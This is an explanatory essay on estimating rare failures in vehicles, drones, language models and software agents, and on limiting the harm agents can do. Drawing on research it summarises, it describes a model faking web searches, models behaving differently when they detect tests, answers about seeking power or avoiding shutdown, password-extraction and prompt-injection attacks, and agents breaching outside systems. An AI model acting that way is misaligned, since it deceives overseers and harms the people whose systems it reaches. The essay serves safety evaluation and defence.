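In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how much test driving would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. They compared the cars with an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

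Waymo reported in September 2026 that its robotaxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. This is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND estimate, but it does not complete the demonstration, because those 275 million miles must be free of deaths and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. If one death counted against the cars, they would need about 435 million miles. The benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban ones, as Quartz (2026) notes.

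The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is a reduction of 841 crashes, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for Waymo's cars. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo estimates a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for its cars.

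The total of three could be partly luck. But a fleet with an expected total of eight such crashes would have less than a 5 per cent chance of having three or fewer, so the true reduction is probably at least 86 per cent. This figure depends on the estimate for human drivers, which is harder to check than the count of Waymo's crashes.

The same distance is too short to estimate the death rate precisely. At the American average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, an analyst needs about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k for k events. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need millions and possibly billions of miles, and that they should look for other ways to test. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between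 March and June 2026. At that pace, the company would reach 8.8 billion miles in a little over 40 years, and by then it would have replaced the software many times.

### Making rare conditions common

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality and then correct for the exaggeration. This method is called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After simulating n scenarios x₁, …, xₙ, the engineers estimate

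P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The weight p/q divides each failure's contribution by the factor by which the simulator increased its probability.

For example, suppose a drone crashes on landing only in violent gusts, which occur on one landing in 100,000. The engineers add a violent gust to half of 1,000 simulated landings, and the drone crashes in 100 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two crashes per million landings. With gusts at their natural frequency, the engineers would need to simulate about 50 million landings to see 100 crashes.

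The estimate is only good if the engineers exaggerate the right conditions. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever low sunlight blinds its camera, which happens on one landing in 10,000. If the engineers didn't make low sunlight more common, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 simulations included this failure. In that case, they would still report two crashes per million landings when the true figure was about 102.

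The same problem occurs with language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied how often small models produce a particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, and so estimated their probability as zero. An analyst who accepted that estimate would conclude that the behaviour was impossible.

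*Multilevel splitting* approaches a rare failure in stages. The engineers choose a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

To estimate how often a drone might hit a school, engineers could simulate ordinary flights and keep the 10% that come closest to it. They then simulate many variations of those flights and again keep the closest 10%. After six rounds, they reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 simulations per round, this takes 6,000 simulations, whereas a million ordinary ones would produce the event only once on average. The method works only for failures that develop gradually, so it would not help with a bug like the one in the F-22s, which appeared all at once at the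 date line.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a random prompt made each of twelve language models write an extremely long answer or, for ten of the models, repeat itself endlessly. Some of the estimates used only 200 prompts. By the rule of three, 200 clean results from ordinary sampling would give an upper limit of 1.5 per cent, which is too high to be useful for a rare behaviour. But the prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and the results changed with how the researchers generated them. They therefore present the figures as a standard measure for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

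### Searching for failures

Engineers sometimes need examples of failures more than they need a rate. *Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first used on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, searches for the most probable way to make a system fail. At each step of the simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance d, such as a gust or a sensor error. A run's score is

Σₜ log p(dₜ) + a bonus if the run ends in failure

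If the disturbances are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so failures caused by more probable sequences score higher. For example, a drone might crash in a single one-in-a-million gust, and also in three moderate gusts in a row that each have a probability of 1 in 50. The three gusts score higher because their combined probability is 1 in 125,000, eight times that of the single gust. They are also more useful to know about, because an engineer is less likely to have thought of them.

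In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published a related method for traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to cut in or brake when this was likely to cause a crash, and to drive normally the rest of the time. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Because they tracked how much more often the simulated drivers made each dangerous move than real drivers do, they could use importance weights to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

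A search without such weights does not give a failure rate. If an adaptive stress test produces 40 crashes in 1,000 runs, that 4 per cent measures how good the algorithm is at causing crashes. The probability of the worst sequence it found is not the failure rate either. If 5,000 sequences that lead to failure each have a probability of one in a billion, the system fails five times in a million uses. And if the search finds no failures, it may not have tried the sequences that cause them. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, in which a program looks for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Red teaming can reveal where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is.

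Finding realistic examples is also still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a program to generate probable examples of a rare behaviour in a language model. No earlier method did better than the simple baseline of sampling the model until the behaviour occurs and then training it further on those examples. The baseline needs a few examples from ordinary sampling before training can start, so it is of little help with the rarest behaviour.

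### Averages that never settle

Severity can be even harder to estimate than frequency, because a few enormous losses can dominate the total. A common model for this situation is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α, for x ≥ x₀

X is the loss from one failure, x₀ is the smallest loss, and α controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α = 1 and x₀ is one unit, one failure in ten causes a loss of more than 10 units, and one in a thousand causes a loss of more than 1,000.

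With α = 1, the average loss is infinite. A firm cannot lose an infinite amount, but setting a maximum does not solve the problem. If no loss can exceed c units, the average is 1 + ln c, which is 7.9 units for a maximum of 1,000 and 14.8 for a maximum of a million. An analyst with records of a few hundred failures would probably see no loss close to either maximum, so she could not tell from her data which average was right. When α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite even without a maximum, but the observed average can still jump after a single large loss.

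The worst loss so far is a poor bound for the same reason. After 1,000 failures, the next 1,000 have an even chance of including a new record loss, whatever the distribution. The size of the new record does depend on the distribution. With α = 1, half of all new records are at least twice the old one, and one in ten is at least ten times as large. If losses followed an exponential distribution with an average of one unit, the worst of 1,000 would be about 7 units, and a new record would exceed it by one unit on average.

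Small errors in α also matter a great deal. If the true value is 1, one failure in a million causes a loss of more than a million units. An analyst who estimated α as 1.5 would put that threshold at 10,000 units, a hundred times too low. She has to estimate α from the largest losses in her records, which are always few.

Whether a system has a long tail of rare, very large losses depends on what can limit the harm. A falling drone's mass and speed limit the damage it can do. Knight Capital's loss depended on how long its program ran and how far prices moved afterwards, so earlier trading errors of a few thousand dollars would have been poor evidence of how much it could lose in one morning.

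### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models answer so many questions that even tiny failure rates matter. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour that developers never see before release is likely to become prominent afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such behaviour from tests in which it did not occur.

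Their method depends on each query's *elicitation probability*, which most tests do not measure. This is the chance that a random answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a query that produced a safe answer may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001. The researchers can find this probability by asking the same question many times or, for a specific answer, by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

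They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for large scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst query among n, they find the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

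In an invented example, the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. Between these points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. In a straight-line extrapolation, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
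|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Forecast |

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get a model to explain how to make the substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used two of Anthropic's 2024 Claude models and the base version of each.

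The straight-line forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve was also more likely to give a developer false confidence, because it underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line.

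In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the forecast based on the bell curve. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

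Even with an error as large as a factor of 50, a developer can use the forecast to identify a behaviour that has no recorded cases but will probably appear in the first 100,000 uses. The forecast is much weaker evidence that a behaviour will not appear. The researchers also never tested it on deployments more than 1,000 times as large as the sample, and a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

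### A test on real prompts

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

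In one example with a small model, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the worst among 2,050 by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60. The example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons for such errors. The highest scores may curve away from the straight line because the tail is heavier than the method assumes, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. Extending the line differently could not have helped, because the sample contained no information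 about those attacks.

To solve this, they train the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model that is reliably bad is also easy to predict. When they trained without one, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They also warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from each of their larger models, and found leaks in 388 answers from the original model and none from the trained model.

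### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make tests more like real use by testing on what users have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with OpenAI's earlier models and replaced the last answer in each with one from a new model. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would give bad answers after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

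The forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For disallowed content, when a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on a set of difficult prompts that had caused errors in earlier models. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

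The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including how the model's tools worked. If the two environments had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

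The method also made tests harder to recognise, which matters because a model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues used a language model to judge whether conversations were tests. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

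The rule of three still applies to replayed conversations. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of conversations, which is the upper limit the rule gives after 100,000 conversations without a failure. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 30,000 cases. They acknowledge that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

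### When test conditions differ from use

All the estimates so far depend on the tests resembling real use. If they don't, more tests make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a targeting system tested on land in a temperate climate but used at sea in the tropics. They also describe several programs that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These did well at first but became less accurate over the years or when other hospitals adopted them, partly because staff recorded their decisions differently.

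A high average score can hide failures on rare cases. If a program identifies aircraft parts, and 98 per cent of its test cases come from aeroplanes and the rest from helicopters, it can get every helicopter part wrong and still score 98 per cent. Kroll and Berzins recommend checking each group separately, but the analyst has to know which groups matter.

Cummings argues from the record of self-driving cars that developers need real-world testing to find hidden failures, and that relying only on simulation for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She is right that a simulator can reproduce only what its designers put into it. But real-world testing endangers people and, as the mileage figures show, takes a long time, so engineers need both methods.

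Developers can release a system in stages. Jones and colleagues suggest small trial releases, which provide real queries for the next forecast. Developers can use the rule of three to judge how fast a release can safely grow. If n uses have passed without a failure, another n should produce no more than about three failures on average, with 95 per cent confidence. For a stage ten times as large, the limit is about 30. Staged release is sensible for failures that people notice quickly and can correct, but it does not protect against failures that stay hidden until the next stage, or when even one failure is too many. Attackers may also wait until the trial ends or change their methods afterwards.

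Another reply is to keep checking after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability as queries arrive, which could give a warning before the behaviour appears. Kroll and Berzins recommend monitoring the assumptions behind a safety claim. For example, a drone tested only in winds of up to 10 metres per second can land when it measures a stronger wind. This works for conditions that a sensor can measure, but not for differences that nobody has noticed.

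Developers can also test models with public conversations and simulated tools. When Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations from WildChat instead of recent ones from their own users, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so even dated public data were informative. For coding agents, they used another language model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code and past tool responses. A detector did no better than chance at picking out the real session. Both approaches still depend on what people have done before, so if a model gains access to a payment system for the first time, its developer has no earlier payments to replay.

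## Modelling the harm a software agent could do

A developer can work out how much harm an agent could do with access to a payment system, even without past payments to test on. This is harder than for a drone or a car, because no fuel tank or top speed limits where an agent's actions take effect.

### Reach through a network

In 2017, a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on software agents that would defend military networks. The workshop's report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), relates the risk from such a system to its impact and its reach. A weapon's reach is its range, but a networked device may affect every device in its network. Keeping a system off the network does not always contain it either. The report cites Stuxnet, a worm written for one target that spread to the outside world and had unintended effects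 there.

An agent's reach depends mainly on four things:

- *Connections* are the systems and people it can send data or messages to.
- *Credentials* are the passwords and keys it holds or can find.
- *Money* lets it buy services, pay people or place orders.
- *Copies* let it do many things at once. If an agent and each of its copies start another copy every ten minutes, there are 4,096 of them after two hours, all with the same flaws.

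An operator can cap an agent's computing costs, much as a small battery caps a drone's flight, but this does little to limit the harm because deleting a database may take only a few cents' worth of computing.

An analyst can compute a kind of reachable set for a software agent by drawing each computer or account as a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever access to the first gives access to the second. The set contains every point the agent can get to by following arrows. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems in 20 separate groups of 50, and the agent has access to one group. It can affect 50 systems, or all 1,000 if one of those 50 stores an administrator's password that works everywhere. Deleting that password cuts the agent's reach by 95 per cent, and the analyst can calculate this without predicting what the agent would have done with the password.

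The analyst has to include permissions that the agent never normally uses, because an attacker or an unusual task may lead it to use them. She also has to include routes that nobody intended to create, such as a flaw in a web server. A map of granted permissions can leave out places the agent can reach through such routes, in which case the map is not an over-approximation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that AI agents breached several outside organisations' systems in 2026.

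The map also covers only the network, so it leaves out what 10,000 customers might do if the agent emailed them a false safety warning.

### Probability, severity and extent

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to software agents. The two Federal Reserve researchers call their paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. Their version is

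expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × extent

The extent, which they call the "blast radius", is how many records, accounts or systems the action can affect.

The probability that the agent does harm increases with the number of steps it takes, as it did in the slot machine experiment. If each of T steps independently has a probability h of being harmful, the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

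The severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody puts right, 1 − ψ, where

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, if detected)

If a company notices 60 per cent of mistaken payments in time and recovers half of those, ψ is 0.3 and it loses 70 per cent of the money.

Detection can take much longer than an analyst would assume. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The same delay would have mattered far more if the agent had been moving money.

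Extent can easily outweigh the other two factors. For example, two agents might each take a harmful action in one task out of 1,000, but Agent A can affect one system at a time while Agent B can affect 500. The table compares them over a million tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Systems within reach of each action | 1 | 500 | 500 |
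| Most systems affected | 1,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a harmful action may not affect every system the agent can reach. If reviewers stopped 90 per cent of Agent B's harmful actions, its limit would still be 50 times that of Agent A with no review. They would have to stop 99.8 per cent to match Agent A's limit. An operator could get the same result by restricting Agent B to one system at a time.

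Multiplying average values of the three factors can understate the harm, as it did for the drone that came down in the square only on crowded days, because an attack can worsen all three at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps each, 3 per cent of them under attack, and assumed these values:

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful financial action per step | 0.004 | 0.18 |
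| Probability of at least one in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the harm put right | 85% | 25% |
| Relative extent | 1 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, 98 per cent were under attack. The dollar figures aren't evidence about real agents, because the researchers chose the inputs, but multiplying averages underestimates the loss whenever the factors rise together. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the harm separately for ordinary and attacked sessions, then averaging the two results.

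### Can review and reversal replace prevention?

An operator can have people review an agent's actions, prepare to undo them, or remove the agent's ability to take them. Nagaraj and Lee claim that only the last works against irreversible harm, however much the operator spends on the other two. They support this claim with a theorem.

Suppose some sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least θ dollars, and that this happens with probability p. The operator wants to limit the average loss in the worst sessions, say the worst 1 per cent. This is the measure that Majumdar and Pavone call conditional value at risk. If the worst share is 1 − τ, the theorem puts the average at no less than

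θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

for any amount of review and reversal. In the researchers' example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.0059 and 1 − τ is 0.01. Irreversible transfers therefore account for about 59 per cent of the worst sessions, and the average loss among those sessions is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. The operator's limit is $2,500. In the simulation, the average was $147,979 even without any other losses, because most of the transfers were well above $50,000.

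The arithmetic is correct, so the claim depends on the assumptions. Reversal cannot help against an irreversible transfer, by definition. Nagaraj and Lee assume in the theorem that review has no effect on these transfers either, which is true if the reviewer reads a log the next morning but not if the reviewer has to approve each transfer before the bank sends it.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation. If review blocks an irreversible transfer with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. For a $2,500 limit, the theorem therefore requires review to block at least about 91.5 per cent of these transfers. With the larger losses in the simulation, reviewers would have to block at least 98.3 per cent, assuming they miss large and small transfers equally often. A bank that requires two people to approve every large payment might meet this demanding standard.

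Their earlier simulation did let review block irreversible transfers. Reviewers stopped 90 per cent of the harmful actions they looked at, but did not have time to look at them all. With review alone, about 6.6 sessions per 10,000 still had an irreversible transfer, or about 660 a year for an agent that handles a million sessions annually. This is better evidence for prevention than the theorem, although it also depends on invented inputs.

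Having a person approve actions in advance is also hard to sustain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, among the problems of systems that rely on a human check. If an agent makes 300 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful request about once every three days, and approving all the others gets her into the habit of clicking "approve".

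Only a narrower claim is therefore defensible. Checks after the event cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible, but approval beforehand can if the agent cannot bypass it and the reviewers miss very little. Even prevention is incomplete in the model, where the cheapest acceptable design removes only about 99 per cent of the irreversible transfers.

An operator who relies on the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions has to know in advance which are which. Deleting a file and sending a confidential file to a stranger each take a single command, but only the deletion can be reversed, and only if there is a working backup.

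### Limits on authority

An agent's *authority* is what it is permitted and technically able to read, change, spend or start without a human. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides it into four sets: the data the agent may access, what it may infer from them, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the first. An agent allowed to read a customer's bank details should not automatically be able to change them, so the operator also needs a check at the moment of each action.

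The table gives some limits for an agent that handles a company's purchases, along with harm that each limit would still allow.

| Limit | What it bounds | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a day in total | Money spent before the next check | Ordering the wrong medicine for $50 |
| Payments to approved suppliers only | Who can receive money | Paying an approved supplier twice |
| Read-only access to stock records | Changes to the records | Copying them to an outsider |
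| No more than two copies at once | How fast harm builds up | One copy doing serious harm |
| Access ends after eight hours | How long a fault can run | Orders that arrive the next day |

A daily spending limit bounds how much an agent can spend before a person notices. If the limit is $5,000 and somebody checks the accounts once a week, the agent can spend at most $35,000 between checks. The limit has to cover all payments and all copies of the agent together. A cap of $1,000 per payment would still let the agent make 200 payments of $900, or $180,000 in all, and 50 copies with separate daily limits of $5,000 could spend $250,000 a day.

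The limits have to work even when the agent tries to act outside them. An instruction such as "never pay new suppliers" does not meet this condition, because language models cannot reliably tell their operator's instructions from text in an email or on a web page. Syed and colleagues describe tests by Zhan and colleagues in which outsiders' hidden instructions misled an agent based on GPT-4 in roughly one case in four. GPT-4 is now old and newer models may resist better, but a payment service that rejects unknown accounts works whether or not the agent is misled.

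Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send messages. Ten permissions make 45 pairs to check, and 40 make 780. The operator can keep risky permissions apart by splitting the work between two agents, one that reads messages from outside and one that makes payments. This helps only if the first agent cannot pass arbitrary text to the second, since that text could contain a fraudulent instruction.

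Kott and colleagues call restricting the system the first design decision to consider, but they report that researchers disagree about when to do it. Some want boundaries built in from the start, while others would leave a system unconstrained until enough simulation has been done, so that it can find solutions people would not have thought of. These views conflict little as long as the unrestricted system stays in the simulator. They conflict more once the system is in use, because limits tight enough to prevent serious harm may also prevent the system from doing its work. For example, a purchasing agent that can pay only existing suppliers cannot buy from a cheaper new one.

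### Penalising side effects

Some researchers have tried to make an agent avoid unnecessary damage without listing every forbidden action. They subtract a penalty from its reward when it changes its environment more than its task requires. The two best-known versions measure the options that an action removes or creates.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state after the agent's action, s, with a baseline state, s′, in which it did nothing. The penalty is

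d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

S is the set of all states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent can never get there and 1 if it is already there. In the simplest version, R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. The formula counts only states that have become harder to reach, so gains in reachability do not cancel losses.

Suppose an agent can permanently delete any of three files on a computer. Each file is either present or gone, so there are eight possible states, and an agent that has done nothing can still reach all of them. An agent that deletes one file can reach only the four states without that file. It loses four of the eight states, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If the agent moves the file to a recycle bin instead, it can still reach all eight states and the penalty is zero.

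The choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. In one of the DeepMind tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only.

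*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty for action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty for an action depends on the difference between Qᵢ(s, a), which is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is how well it could do so after doing nothing. The agent's reward is the reward for the task minus this penalty, after the penalty has been scaled and multiplied by a weight λ.

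Attainable utility preservation might measure how well an office agent could achieve two other goals, preparing the accounts and emailing every customer. If the agent does nothing, its attainable scores are 10 for the first goal and 4 for the second. Deleting the sales records lowers the first score to 2, a penalty of 8. Taking an administrator's password raises the second score to 9, a penalty of 5. Relative reachability would ignore this gain, but penalising it is useful because an agent with more power can usually do more harm.

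The goals do not have to describe what people value. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and the agent still avoided pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck and left its off-switch alone. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and interact. With just one random goal, the agent avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of performance on the task.

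These are encouraging results for toy problems, but a company's network differs from a grid world in ways that expose several weaknesses:

- *The penalty is a price.* If the agent earns a reward of 1 for freeing space and the penalty of 0.5 has a weight of 1, it will delete the file. The weight has to be above 2 to stop it, and a more valuable task needs a higher weight.
- *Some harm removes no options.* Copying a customer list to an outsider leaves every file where it was, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero unless the state includes who knows what.
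- *Useful changes cost as much as harmful ones.* Closing a security hole also makes some states harder to reach.
- *Inaction is not always safe.* If an agent is managing a chemical plant, doing nothing at the next step may cause an accident, so the baseline is itself harmful.
- *The agent needs a good model of the consequences.* It cannot estimate a penalty for an effect that it does not foresee.

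A limit on an agent's authority still holds if the agent's preferences turn out to be wrong. A penalty works by changing those preferences, so it cannot replace the limit. Penalties could be useful within such limits, where the remaining mistakes are tolerable and too varied to forbid one by one.

### Following a failure step by step

None of these methods estimates how often a particular kind of harm will happen. Analysts can estimate this with an *event tree*, a scenario tree that branches according to whether each safeguard works. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such trees for nuclear accidents. When there are no records for a branch, the analyst asks experts to estimate its probability.

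In a simple example, a fraudulent message asks a purchasing agent to send $20,000 to a new account. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each applies only to cases that passed the previous step.

| Step | Probability | Cases per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent message reaches the agent | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The agent prepares the payment | 5% | 50 |
| The reviewer approves it | 10% | 5 |
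| The bank cannot get the money back | 40% | 2 |

The agent ignores 950 of the 1,000 messages and attempts a payment in response to each of the other 50. The reviewer stops 45 of these payments, the bank recovers three and the company loses two. The expected loss is $40,000 per million tasks, or 4 cents per task.

The reviewer's 10 per cent has to be her error rate for messages that have already fooled the agent, which will often be the most convincing ones. If she approves half of them instead, the company loses $200,000 in ten payments. An expert thinking of ordinary fraud attempts would have missed this, and each number in the table would still have looked reasonable.

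*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) extends the approach to general-purpose AI. Analysts list aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace paths from each to harm in society. They also work backwards from the harm. They then put likelihood and severity into bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Bands are sensible when analysts could not defend a figure as precise as 3.7 per cent, and the written assumptions let critics challenge a particular step.

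Other researchers have tried to base the estimates on test results. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues showed experts which tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to succeed. Later that year, Barrett and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model has roughly this form:

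annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 attackers each try ten times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success. The annual harm is $2.5 million. If an AI model raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to 15 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the annual harm is $7.2 million. Each increase is modest, but together they almost triple the annual harm. Barrett and colleagues took their estimates from experts and from language models acting as experts, and combined them by simulation. They found that AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks.

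These models concern people who misuse AI, but the same structure works for the payment example, in which the agent fails its own operator. The weakest part is the step from a test score to a real success rate, because an exercise has no defenders who notice the intrusion and respond. Estimates from simulated experts are also not independent evidence if the language models were trained on the same reports that the human experts read.

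### Missing paths and disagreeing experts

An event tree can leave out most of the harm even if every branch in it is correct. Suppose somebody changes a supplier's account number in the company's own records, and this affects ten tasks in a million. The agent pays the wrong account, and the reviewer approves all ten payments because she checks them against the same records. If the bank again fails to recover 40 per cent, the company loses four payments, or $80,000. That is twice the loss in the original tree, even though the event is a hundred times rarer than the fraudulent messages.

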